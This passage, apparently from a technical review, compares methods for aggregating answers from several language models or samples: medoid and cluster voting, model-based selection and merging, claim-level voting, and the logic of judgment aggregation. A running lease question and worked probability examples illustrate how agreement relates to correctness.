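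One remedy is to ignore similarities below a cut-off. In the lease example, a cut-off of 0.7 reduces the vague answer's score to zero and leaves the other four tied at 0.9. A cut-off of 0.6 makes things worse, because it removes the similarities between answers in different camps but keeps those with the vague answer. The vague answer then leads by 2.60 to 1.55. Clustering first and taking the medoid of the largest cluster avoids this problem if the clusters are right.

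Eikema and colleagues tested both remedies on 30 responses per question, all sampled from one model. A judge model compared the chosen responses with GPT-4o's on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants. On single-turn questions, the ordinary medoid won 76.3% of the comparisons, the medoid of the largest cluster won 80.0%, and the medoid with a cut-off won 90.0%. On longer conversations, the cut-off did slightly worse than the ordinary medoid, so its advantage may not be general.

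### Asking a model to choose

A program can also have a language model choose the answer. In universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model receives all the responses in one prompt and selects the most consistent one. The method needs no threshold, embeddings or clusters. The model returns only its choice, so the user doesn't learn how many responses supported it.

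Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on eight samples from a single model. With Google's PaLM 2-L, the chosen response was right on 90.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 90.4% for a vote on the extracted numbers and 82.9% for a random sample. On the free-text questions of TruthfulQA, another model rated 67.7% of the chosen responses as truthful, compared with 62.9% of random ones. Shuffling the responses made little difference.

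Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the researchers raised the number of samples from eight to 16. They suggest that the model had trouble with counting and with reading the longer prompt. Today's models would probably handle 16 short responses better, but a prompt that contains every response still grows with the size of the group.

The instruction for choosing an answer also matters. Asking for the most detailed summary of a government report, instead of the most consistent one, raised a word-overlap score from 40.2 to 42.4, which suggests that detail was a better guide to a good summary than agreement.

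*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) reports how often universal self-consistency picks an answer from the largest group. Averaged over seven question sets, it did so 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Random picks did so 75% to 86% of the time, because the largest group usually contains most of the sampled answers. The extra call that universal self-consistency requires added 7% to 18% to the running time and 8% to 20% to memory use.

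The method needs only text, so it would work on answers from different systems. It is hard to predict how it would handle the vague lease answer. "It depends on the lease" contradicts none of the other four answers, so a model could reasonably select it as the most consistent.

### Using the model's own representations

Oh and Lee designed Latent Self-Consistency to find the largest group more reliably and at a lower cost. It works as follows:

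1. The model writes ten responses to a question.
2. The program adds six special tokens to the end of each response and runs the model on those tokens. The model reuses the calculations it stored while writing, so this takes very little time.
3. The program averages the model's internal representations of the six tokens, which gives one embedding per response.
4. It compares the embeddings by cosine similarity and scores each response.

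Oh and Lee trained the six tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged. Using labels from a language model, the training pulled together the embeddings of responses with the same final answer and pushed apart those with different answers.

The score replaces each similarity *S* with an exponential, so that close matches count for more:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

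In the lease example, the vague answer still wins, by 3.67 to 3.34. A smaller constant would give close matches more weight, and at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the camp members would win.

An optional step estimates the size of the largest group and compares each response only with that many of its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours, each camp member has an average similarity of 0.775, compared with 0.65 for the vague answer. This rules out the vague answer, but the four camp members tie, so the method would return one of them without any sign that the camps were evenly split.

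Oh and Lee tested the method on samples from three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It chose a member of the largest group 97.8% of the time on short answers and 92.4% on long ones, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for universal self-consistency. GPT-4.1 identified the largest group for long answers, so the long-answer figures depend on its judgement.

The improvement in the answers themselves was much smaller. The average score on long-answer tasks was 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than with universal self-consistency. On short answers, the basic method scored 0.1 points higher than an ordinary vote for one model and slightly lower for the other two. This suggests that the method is good at finding the largest group, but that an answer from that group is often no better than one picked by a less reliable method.

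Latent Self-Consistency adds at most 0.9% to the running time, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Different models also have different internal representations, so we can't compare their embeddings directly. For a group of different systems, a separate embedding model would have to read the answers. Oh and Lee tested an ordinary embedding model on samples from their smallest model, and it reached 43.9% on MATH, compared with 52.6% for Latent Self-Consistency. After similar training, the embedding model reached 50.4%, so most of the advantage came from the training rather than from access to the internals.

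### Ranking answers within the largest cluster

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the cluster and medoid rules. They draw 64 samples from one model, convert them to embeddings with a small separate model, and keep only the largest cluster. They then score each remaining sample by its average cosine similarity to the others.

They use the scores to train the model, not to choose an answer for a user. The highest- and lowest-scoring samples form a pair, and the model learns to prefer the higher-scoring one. The results therefore indicate whether central answers tend to be better than peripheral ones, but not whether the top-scoring answer is right.

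Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on translation and summaries with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training improved the scores in almost every setting. For example, the overlap between one model's translations from German and the reference translations rose from 16.4 to 20.2 on a 100-point scale. When they reversed the pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the less central answer, it usually did worse than with no training. This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about quality.

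Without the clustering step, the weakest Llama model did worse, while a small Qwen model did equally well or slightly better. The Llama model wrote more off-topic answers, which clustering removed. With clustering but no ranking, both models improved much less.

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Building the training pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time the same models needed to evaluate their own answers. For 64 answers, it needs 64 embeddings and 2,016 quick similarity calculations, whereas an equivalence judge would need 2,016 calls.

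The method suits large groups. *Semantic Voting* recommends at least 32 samples, and the smallest cluster size it tested was three. In the lease example, neither camp of two would be large enough to form a cluster.

### One centre or several

Embedding-Based Agreement, the method of Ontalvilla and colleagues, also looks for the largest cluster, but it tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the grouping with the best silhouette score. This score is high when answers are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. The method then returns the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The method needs no threshold, but the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so the program will split the answers even when they all agree, unless it makes an exception for that case.

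The lease example shows another weakness. The silhouette score is 0.57 when the vague answer, "it depends on the lease", is kept separate from the two camps, and 0.60 when it is put in one of them. The method therefore adds it to one camp, which then wins 3–2. The vague answer is equally close to both camps, so the choice between them is arbitrary, but it determines whether the tenant is told yes or no.

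Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the method on up to 256 samples from one model at a time. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 84.5% with one sample to 86.7% with four, 87.8% with eight and 89.9% with 256. A group of different systems will usually supply only a few answers, and at that size the gain in this test was about two or three points.

With eight samples, Embedding-Based Agreement had no clear advantage over universal self-consistency. Universal self-consistency was slightly better for Qwen on MATH500 and for Llama 3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Embedding-Based Agreement was better for Qwen on HumanEval. With more samples, the prompts for universal self-consistency eventually became too long for the models to read.

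The same experiments allow a test of the medoid rule. Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the answer nearest the centre of all the samples, without clusters. If every embedding has the same length, that answer is also the medoid under cosine similarity, because

$$\sum_j e_i \cdot e_j = e_i \cdot \sum_j e_j$$

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*, and the sum on the right points towards the centre.

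The paper describes the two rules as performing almost equally well, but its full results support this only for Llama. With 256 samples, both rules reached about 63.9% for Llama. For Qwen, the cluster rule reached 89.9% and the overall centre only 85.3%, less than one point above a random sample. Clustering first therefore seems safer, although the evidence comes from two models and one set of problems.

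Embedding the whole response also lowered accuracy when the final answer was easy to extract. An ordinary vote on Llama's extracted answers reached 71.9%, eight points more than the cluster rule did with full responses. The embeddings also reflected differences in reasoning and wording, which shouldn't affect a vote on the result. If each system can put its conclusion in a separate field, counting the conclusions is more accurate and takes less computation.

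Each test in the table's third column used samples from one model at a time, so none shows how well a rule works across different systems. Embeddings may place answers from related models close together because they share a style, which would give a family of similar systems an unfair advantage.

| Rule | Result in the lease example | Largest number of samples in the main tests | Main cost after the answers exist |
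|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, with a threshold of 0.8 | 2–2 tie | Varies | Comparisons between answers |
| Medoid of the whole group | Vague answer | 30 in the MT-Bench test | A similarity for each pair |
| Universal self-consistency | Unpredictable | 8 in the original tests | One long model call |
| Latent Self-Consistency | Vague answer, or a camp member with the extra step | 10 | At most 0.9% more time, plus training |
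| Semantic Voting | No cluster, if the minimum size is three | 64 | One embedding per answer |
| Embedding-Based Agreement | A camp member, chosen arbitrarily | 256 | One embedding per answer |

### Weighting systems by past reliability

All these rules treat each answer equally, whoever wrote it. That makes sense for samples from one model, but different systems may have different records. Suppose that one system has been right on 90% of similar yes-or-no questions and two others on 60%. The better system now says yes and the others say no. If their errors are independent and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the probability that yes is right is

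$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4^2}{0.9 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2} = 0.8$$

An ordinary vote would return "no". For a vote to follow the probabilities, each system must have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its past accuracy. The better system has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so "yes" wins.

These weights don't carry over directly to free text, where many different answers are possible. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and wrong systems choose at random among the nine wrong ones. Two weaker systems are then unlikely to pick the same wrong answer. With the same accuracies, if they agree with each other but not with the better system, their answer is right about 67% of the time and the better system's about 30%. In practice, some mistakes are much more common than others, so the right weights depend on how often systems share a mistake as well as how often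 each is right.

Weights can break the 2–2 tie in the lease example. Under the cluster rule, the camp with the better record wins. Under the weighted medoid, the result depends on whether an answer's score includes its similarity to itself. Including self-similarity in an unweighted score adds one to every total, so the ranking stays the same. Leaving it out of a weighted score means that a trusted system's weight helps every answer except its own. Suppose both systems in the trusted camp have weight *w* and the rest have weight 1. Without self-similarity, the vague answer scores 1.3*w* + 1.3 and a member of the trusted camp scores 0.9*w* + 1.25, so the vague answer wins however large *w* is. With self-similarity, the trusted camp wins once *w* exceeds 1.75.

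Weights based on a track record are also reliable only if the record is long enough. A system that got 16 of 20 questions right has a measured accuracy of 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way, so its lead over a system that got 14 right could easily be luck. Equal weights are a reasonable default until the records are longer. Even a long record in tax law may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions about leases.

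Weights can come from the current responses instead of past ones. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, score each group of matching answers by its size and by how similar the model's internal activity was while it wrote them. They argue that very different activity behind the same answer may indicate incoherent reasoning. They tested four models on multiple-choice questions, with six or 12 responses per question. On questions where the responses disagreed, the method was on average 0.8 to 1.8 points more accurate than an ordinary vote. A version that replaced internal activity with an entailment classifier gained 0.5 to 1.1 points. The classifier needs only text, so this version could combine answers from different systems, but the experiments used one model at a time.

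### When the minority is right

Choosing the most common answer means discarding the others, some of which may be correct. Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right on 78.4% of questions, but at least one system is right on 97.3%. On the 18.9% of questions that make up the difference, only one system is right and the other two outvote it.

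An unusual answer can still be right. Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the answer farthest from the centre of 256 samples. That answer was right on 30% of MATH500 problems for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Many of these were probably easy problems where nearly every sample was right and the farthest one was just worded unusually. Still, a rule that treats distance from the group as a sign of error would reject many good answers.

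A model that chooses among the answers can sometimes pick a correct answer that only a minority gave. On TruthfulQA, with the largest model Oh and Lee tested, universal self-consistency picked from the largest group 86.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for Latent Self-Consistency. Its answers were still truthful slightly more often, 50.6% compared with 48.8%. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to the choosing model's own reasoning. That reasoning can help when the plurality may be repeating a common misconception. But the model is then judging which answer is right instead of measuring agreement, and it may also overrule a correct plurality.

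Discarding an answer can also remove a warning. If the lease does forbid leaving in the first year, only C is right. A and B still form the largest cluster, and a first-year tenant who follows their advice may give notice that has no legal effect. An ordinary vote doesn't account for the fact that missing a necessary warning could cost months of rent, while reading an unnecessary one takes a few seconds.

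A program can return the plurality answer along with the number of systems that supported it and one answer from each of the other clusters. The tenant can then check the lease for a first-year rule, which is better evidence than another vote.

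## Merging parts of several answers

If a program lists the minority answers beside the winner, the tenant has to combine them. A program that merges answers does this itself and writes a new one. For the lease question, the merged answer could include both C's first-year rule and E's fee, which no system mentioned together, but it could also contain a mistake that no system made.

### Voting on whole answers or on parts

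When each program in a redundant system returned several values at once, engineers could vote on the complete output or on each value separately. According to Torres-Pomales, voting on each value separately produces more agreements, but the chosen values may be inconsistent with one another, and voting on the complete output is more likely to choose a correct one.

Under the strict standard, a vote on whole lease answers gives A and B two votes out of five, which is not a majority. A vote on parts looks like this:

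| Part | For | Against | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At some point, the tenant may leave without the landlord's consent | A, B, C, E | D | None |
| The notice period is about two months | A, B, C, E | None | D |
| The tenant must first complete a year | C | None | A, B, D, E |
| The tenant must pay a fee | E | None | A, B, C, D |

If a part needs support from three of the five systems to be included, the merged answer is "Yes, with two months' notice". Each part has four votes, although only two systems gave that answer without further conditions.

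The fee loses the vote because four systems didn't mention it. System A may have left it out because there is no fee or because it didn't check for one. The fee loses 4–1 if silence counts as a vote against it, but wins 1–0 if silence counts as no vote. The program can settle this by asking those four systems directly whether the tenant must pay a fee, which takes four more calls.

Voting on parts can also separate details that belong together. Suppose seven systems answer a similar question. Three answer one month's notice with a fee, two answer two months with no fee, and two answer three months with no fee. One month is the most common notice period and four of the seven answers have no fee, so the merged answer is one month's notice with no fee, which is a better deal than any of the seven answers described.

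A voter can compare whole outputs first and compare smaller parts only if it finds no agreement. Torres-Pomales notes that this makes the system return an output more often but also makes it less safe and reliable. A program that uses this method on text should tell the user at which level it found agreement.

The argument for voting on parts gets stronger as answers get longer. *Using Multiple Versions of Speech Input in Phone Recognition* notes that as a recording gets longer, any one transcript is less likely to be entirely right, although different transcripts may be right in different places. Suppose three systems each make the same ten claims, each claim is right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent. One system gets all ten right 35% of the time, and at least two of the three do so only 28% of the time. A majority vote on each claim gets all ten right 75% of the time. Real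 claims often depend on one another, so the actual benefit is probably smaller.

### From words to claims

Speech researchers used voting to merge texts part by part long before language models could write answers. *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) introduced ROVER, which combines transcripts from several speech recognisers. It lines up the transcripts so that corresponding words share a slot, and puts a blank where a transcript has no word. It then picks the most common entry in each slot, counting a blank as a vote for leaving the word out.

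On a 1997 benchmark, the best of five recognisers got 44.9% of words wrong. A plain vote lowered this to 39.7%, and a vote that also used the recognisers' confidence scores lowered it to 39.4%. The gain was possible because the recognisers made different mistakes. The best two had almost the same error rate, but in about 1,500 of 5,919 segments with errors, only one of the two was wrong.

Fiscus also reported that ROVER ignores the neighbouring words when it votes on a slot, and that the order in which it combines the transcripts can affect the result. In an earlier test with three recognisers, the plain vote tied on 5,320 of about 30,000 words, and the program broke these ties arbitrarily. Several wrong recognisers could also outvote a single correct one.

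Transcripts are fairly easy to line up because they all follow the same recording. Answers to a question can make the same points in any order, so a program has to match them by meaning:

1. Split each answer into claims, which are short statements that can be true or false on their own.
2. Compare the claims and group those that mean the same, with an equivalence judge or embeddings.
3. Count how many answers support each group, and drop the groups with too little support.
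4. Have a model turn the remaining claims into one answer.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, applied these steps to 50 samples from one model. To save computation, they treated each sentence as a claim. They grouped the sentences by embedding, dropped the small groups and gave the longest sentence from each remaining group to the model.

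The method was tested on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts for a full answer. With ChatGPT, the merged answers contained 44.1% of the expected facts, compared with 39.1% when the same groups were used to pick a single sample and 37.1% for an ordinary sample. Part of the gain probably came from length, because the merged answers averaged 101 words and the chosen samples 65. Counting each group's members worked almost as well as checking the group against Wikipedia, which yielded 45.0% of the facts, at least for this model and these questions.

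Splitting by sentence would not help with the lease answers, because each is a single sentence. Also, if a lenient comparator groups A, B and E, the rule of keeping the longest sentence selects E's, and the fee enters the merged answer counted as having three votes.

Splitting an answer into smaller claims can remove their conditions. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of how information changes as AI agents interact, has a model split texts into claims but keep any condition, quantity, negation or expression of uncertainty that affects the meaning. Under this rule, C's answer is one claim, that a tenant may leave with two months' notice after the first year. No other system made that claim, so it has one vote. Keeping the condition therefore makes agreement rarer, as it does when voting on whole answers.

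*SimulRAG* (2025), a later method for scientific questions, adds a check to the four steps. It picks out low-confidence claims that a scientific simulator can test, and runs the simulator before deciding which claims to keep. A claim that only one answer supports can therefore still be kept if the simulation supports it. For the lease question, the equivalent would be to look for a fee in the lease itself.

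### Having a model write the merged answer

A program can skip the counting and have a model read all the answers and write a new one. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Fine-Grained Self-Consistency. The model is given several samples, usually five, and instructed to extract what most of them share and combine it into a final response.

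One of their examples is a news story about the tennis player Andy Murray's wedding. The merged summary includes where the wedding is, where the couple met and when they got engaged, though no single sample has all three. But it omits that the wedding is on Saturday, which three of the five samples mention, and calls Murray a two-time Grand Slam champion, which only one sample does. A model told to extract the consensus may not count how many samples include each detail.

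With GPT-3.5-turbo, the merged programs solved 74.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 70.5% for universal self-consistency, in which a model picks one sample. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same model scored 81.0% with merging and 82.0% with an ordinary vote. With GPT-4, merging scored 91.3% and voting 88.8%. Merging seems to need a fairly capable model, and it helps less when a program can count the final answers.

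Other methods combine answers from different models. LLM-Blender ranks answers by comparing them in pairs, then has a model write a fused response (Wu, Li and colleagues, *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, 2026). In the public LLM Council software, the models review one another's anonymous answers, and then a "chairman" model writes the final one.

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only open-source models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers against reference answers, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

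*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that gain came from mixing different models or just from merging several answers. They kept the merging prompt but replaced the answers from six models with six samples from the strongest one, a method they call Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and a two-layer mixture of all six models scored 59.1%. Alone, the strongest model scored 53.1% and the others between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture gave the merging model many poorer answers.

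The result was similar for three specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, merging samples from that subject's specialist beat all 13 mixtures that Li and colleagues tried. When they combined the subjects into one test, two mixtures scored higher, but by only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

Self-MoA works only if someone knows which model is best for the question. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed unpredictably across four kinds of task. In the study, small groups of models discussed a question before agreeing on an estimate, and averaging the groups' estimates was more accurate than averaging a much larger number of independent estimates. This supports using a diverse group when the best model is unknown, although estimates are much easier to combine than written answers.

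Wu and colleagues tested merging on long answers from recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without access to outside sources. Grok 4.6 then read the three answers and wrote notes on their claims, conflicts, calculations and sources. A separate call to Grok 4.6 wrote the final answer from the question and the notes. Another model marked every answer against a list of requirements for that question.

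The merged answers scored 70.98 out of 100 on average, compared with 70.52 for Claude, 64.81 for GPT and 62.65 for Gemini. The lead over Claude is too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question with hindsight would have given 72.35. Merging roughly matched the best system without anyone having to identify it in advance, but it took five model calls instead of one.

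Wu and colleagues also counted how many of the requirements remained after merging. They compared their two-stage method with direct fusion, in which Grok reads the three answers and writes the final one in a single call.

| Systems whose answers met a requirement | Two-stage answer also met it | Direct fusion also met it |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |
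| None | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The instructions for the notes warned that agreement alone does not establish truth, but points with more support were still far more likely to be kept. About half of the useful points that only one system had made were lost. C's first-year rule would be such a point.

It is unclear whether the separate notes improve the answer. The two-stage method scored 1.87 points higher than direct fusion overall, but its two calls produced about three times as much text. On 68 questions where the provider reported the same Grok version for both methods, direct fusion scored 1.69 points higher.

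### Models trained to merge

The merging models described so far followed instructions and had no special training for the task. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a merging model, AggLM, to recover correct answers that a vote would discard. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and gave it mathematics problems with eight attempted solutions each. They told it in the prompt that some, all or none of the attempts might be correct. The model then wrote its own solution and received a reward of one if the final answer was right and zero otherwise.

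The balance of hard and easy training problems affected the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues called a set of attempts hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. On AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a model trained only on hard sets scored 46.1%, and one trained on all the available sets, most of them easy, scored 46.7%. A model trained on every hard set and half as many easy ones scored 50.0%.

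For comparison, a single attempt was right 35.7% of the time, merging the attempts with the untrained model scored 44.9%, and an ordinary vote scored 45.9%. At least one of the eight attempts was right 61.4% of the time, so the trained model still missed many correct answers. It gained most over voting when the largest group of matching answers was small. It also worked on attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, although the gain on AIME25 was only one point. According to Zhao and colleagues, Qi and colleagues trained a similar model at about the same time and reported modest gains.

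This kind of training needs answers that a program can grade. The reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't teach the model to keep a caveat or leave a doubtful claim out of an explanation. For legal or medical advice, people or a judge model would have to provide the reward, and the model might learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting on each part separately can produce a contradiction even if every system's answer is consistent. Suppose three systems consider a contract dispute in which the defendant is liable only if the contract is valid and the defendant breached it.

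| System | The contract is valid | The defendant breached it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system applies the rule correctly, but the majority verdicts break it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts, and mentions earlier versions from 1922 and 1952.

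List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a cleverer way of counting cannot remove the problem. When some of the claims are logically connected, as they are here, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of answers, as long as each answer is consistent and takes a position on every claim.
- It treats all systems equally, so swapping two systems' answers changes nothing.
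- It decides each claim only from the systems' verdicts on that claim, and uses the same rule for every claim.
- Its result is complete, consistent and closed under deduction. In other words, it accepts or rejects every claim, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

A merging method therefore has to give up at least one condition.

**Accepting any combination of answers.** In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that the dilemma disappears if the systems can be put in a line so that, for every claim, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. In the contract case, the first claim puts System 3 at one end and the second puts System 2 at the other. System 1 must then be in the middle, but it is the only one that accepts liability, so no order works. A program can't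 make the systems' answers fit this pattern, so it can only abstain when they don't.

**Treating systems equally.** Giving a more reliable system extra weight guarantees consistency only if its weight exceeds that of all the others combined. The merged answer is then just that system's own answer.

**Deciding each claim separately, by the same rule,** is often the most reasonable condition to drop. A program can count the systems' votes on validity and breach and work out liability from the results. The result is that the defendant is liable, although two of the three systems disagree. Or it can count only the votes on liability, which gives a result of not liable but no agreed reason for it.

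The better choice depends on whether it is worse to find the defendant liable wrongly or to clear them wrongly. Suppose each system judges each of the first two claims correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the defendant is liable, voting on the reasons gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and voting on liability gives it 70% of the time. If the contract is valid but the defendant did not breach it, voting on the reasons is right 91% of the time and voting on liability 93%.

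The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a third, distance-based approach. One version chooses the consistent set of verdicts that differs from the systems' verdicts in the fewest places overall. Here, each system's own set differs from each of the other two in two places, for a total of four. Rejecting all three claims gives a total of five. The three original answers therefore tie, so this method needs a tie-break.

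A model that reads all the answers also judges their claims together, so it can produce a consistent text. But unless its instructions specify a rule, the user can't tell whether it decided on the reasons first or the verdict first.

**Completeness.** Atomic Self-Consistency drops claims with little support, so its merged answer may take no position on some of them. To rule out the contradiction in the contract case, a claim needs support from more than two thirds of the systems. If "valid", "breached" and "not liable" each had that much support, fewer than a third of the systems would reject each one. At least one system would then accept all three and contradict itself. In general, if a contradiction needs *k* claims, the required support is

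$$\text{support} > \frac{k-1}{k}$$

To rule out a contradiction among ten claims, the program would have to keep only claims that more than 90% of the systems support. In the contract case, exactly two thirds of the systems support each majority claim, so the program would drop them all.

**Closure under deduction.** A high threshold can keep the reasons for a conclusion but drop the conclusion. Suppose a fourth system agrees with System 1. Three of the four systems then accept that the contract is valid, three that the defendant breached it, and two that the defendant is liable. If a claim needs support from more than two thirds of the systems, the merged answer includes both reasons but no verdict on liability. A reader will naturally conclude that the defendant is liable, although only half of the systems accept that.

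**Consistency.** ROVER votes on each slot separately and does not check whether the combined result makes sense. The same approach would produce the answer that the contract is valid, the defendant breached it and the defendant is not liable. Reporting the three vote counts would be more useful, because they are all true and don't contradict one another.

### Finding lost caveats and new mistakes

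A merged answer can be consistent and still misrepresent the answers it combines. To find claims that the merging model added, a program can split the merged answer into claims and compare each one with the submitted answers. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research agents revise reports, uses a judge to decide whether the source supports a claim, contradicts it or provides insufficient evidence. The same check can be applied to a merged answer by using the submitted answers as the sources.

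The judge should compare each claim with one answer at a time. In the example with seven systems, the claim that the tenant must give one month's notice and pay no fee would seem well supported if the judge saw all the answers together, because some support the first part and others the second, but no single answer supports both. Such a claim may still be right, since a good merger can correct mistakes that every system made, but the submitted answers are not enough to justify it.

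To find losses, the reverse check looks for each submitted claim in the merged answer. The claim's scope and strength must match too. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examines cases in which research agents keep a claim but change one or both. In one example, a careful version reports that one model scored higher than another. It adds that the studies used different evaluation settings, so the scores do not establish which model is better. Without that addition, the scores would still be accurate, but readers would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

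The check can miss such changes, depending on the instructions for splitting the answers. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of answering questions from documents, uses splitting instructions that leave out hedges. That is reasonable for checking facts against sources, but it would hide the loss of a word like "probably". *Beyond Final Outcomes* keeps the uncertainty and scores each text's position on a claim from 0 (rejection) to 1 (strong support). A program could use such scores to flag a claim that was tentative in the submitted answers but firm in the merged one.

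Intermediate notes help a reviewer find where a caveat was lost. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the notes for a question about New Zealand's steel market included an instruction to present one system's employment figures as a "range, not official", and the final answer did so. For a question about insurance for journalists, the notes ruled out ranking insurers without comparing their policies. The final answer gave no firm ranking and lost marks because the list of requirements included one. A score that rewards firm recommendations can therefore penalise a careful merged answer.

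Lost facts can also change the conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had groups of agents discuss cases that a model judged correctly when it had all the facts. The groups' final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. Agents in a discussion pass information on over several rounds, so they have more chances to lose it than a model that merges answers once.

The checks are sometimes wrong too. When *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* repeated its check of claims against sources, 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed, although the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points. The check is therefore better for comparing two merging methods than for deciding whether the sources support a particular sentence. For advice such as the lease answer, it makes sense to run the check twice and have a person read every condition that either run marks as missing.

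## What agreement between systems shows about correctness

A check can show that a merged answer accurately reflects the submitted answers, but not that those answers are right. Returning the plurality answer, taking the medoid and merging claims all favour what several systems have in common, which makes sense only if agreement is evidence of correctness.

### The argument from agreement

The case for trusting an answer because several systems gave it has four premises:

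1. On the question asked, each system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
2. The systems err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.
3. Wrong answers scatter, so two systems that are both wrong will rarely give the same answer.
4. The comparator is accurate, so answers that count as the same really do say the same thing.

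If all four hold, systems will often agree because they are right and seldom for any other reason.

The first premise can hold even for a system that is right only 40% of the time, as long as each wrong answer comes up less often than that. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason why the right answer to a reasoning problem can win with fewer than half of the votes.

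Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, worked out how reliable such a vote is. They consider *N* independent samples from one model, where *p*₁ is the probability of the right answer and *p*₂ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities of the wrong ones. If *p*₁ is the largest, then

$$\Pr(\text{the vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} \exp(-N d_k^2), \qquad d_k = \sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k}$$

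Each term in the sum is an upper bound on the chance that one particular wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, the formula guarantees that a vote among 100 samples is right at least 90% of the time. With 32 samples or fewer, it guarantees nothing, although the vote may still be accurate.

If some wrong answer *k* is more likely than the right one, the result reverses:

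$$\Pr(\text{the vote is right}) \le \exp(-N d_k^2)$$

If each sample has a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one, a vote among five samples is right at most 84% of the time, and a vote among 100 is right at most 3% of the time.

The first premise therefore has to hold for each question, not just on average. Suppose a model always answers 70% of questions correctly and, for each of the others, gives one wrong answer every time. Ten samples from it will agree on every question, and their answer will be right 70% of the time, as often as a single sample.

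Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's answers can agree with each other and still often be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the majority answer among 50 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong 52% of the time, and 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Agreement was more informative for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate fell from 48% to 36% under the same condition. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set tested, agreement had a weak to moderate positive correlation with correctness.

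### A worked example with two systems

Suppose that two different systems are each right on 70% of questions, that each question has one right answer, and that they err independently. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. If there are three equally likely wrong answers, they choose the same one in a third of the cases where both are wrong, which is 3% of all questions. The chance that both are right, given that they agree, is

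$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.03} \approx 94\%$$

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Both right | Comparator reports agreement | Both right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, three wrong answers | 49% | 52.0% | 94% |
| Independent errors, 100 wrong answers | 49% | 49.1% | 99.8% |
| The same, but the comparator merges 5% of differing pairs | 49% | 51.6% | 95% |
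| Both err on 20% of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those | 60% | 72.0% | 83% |

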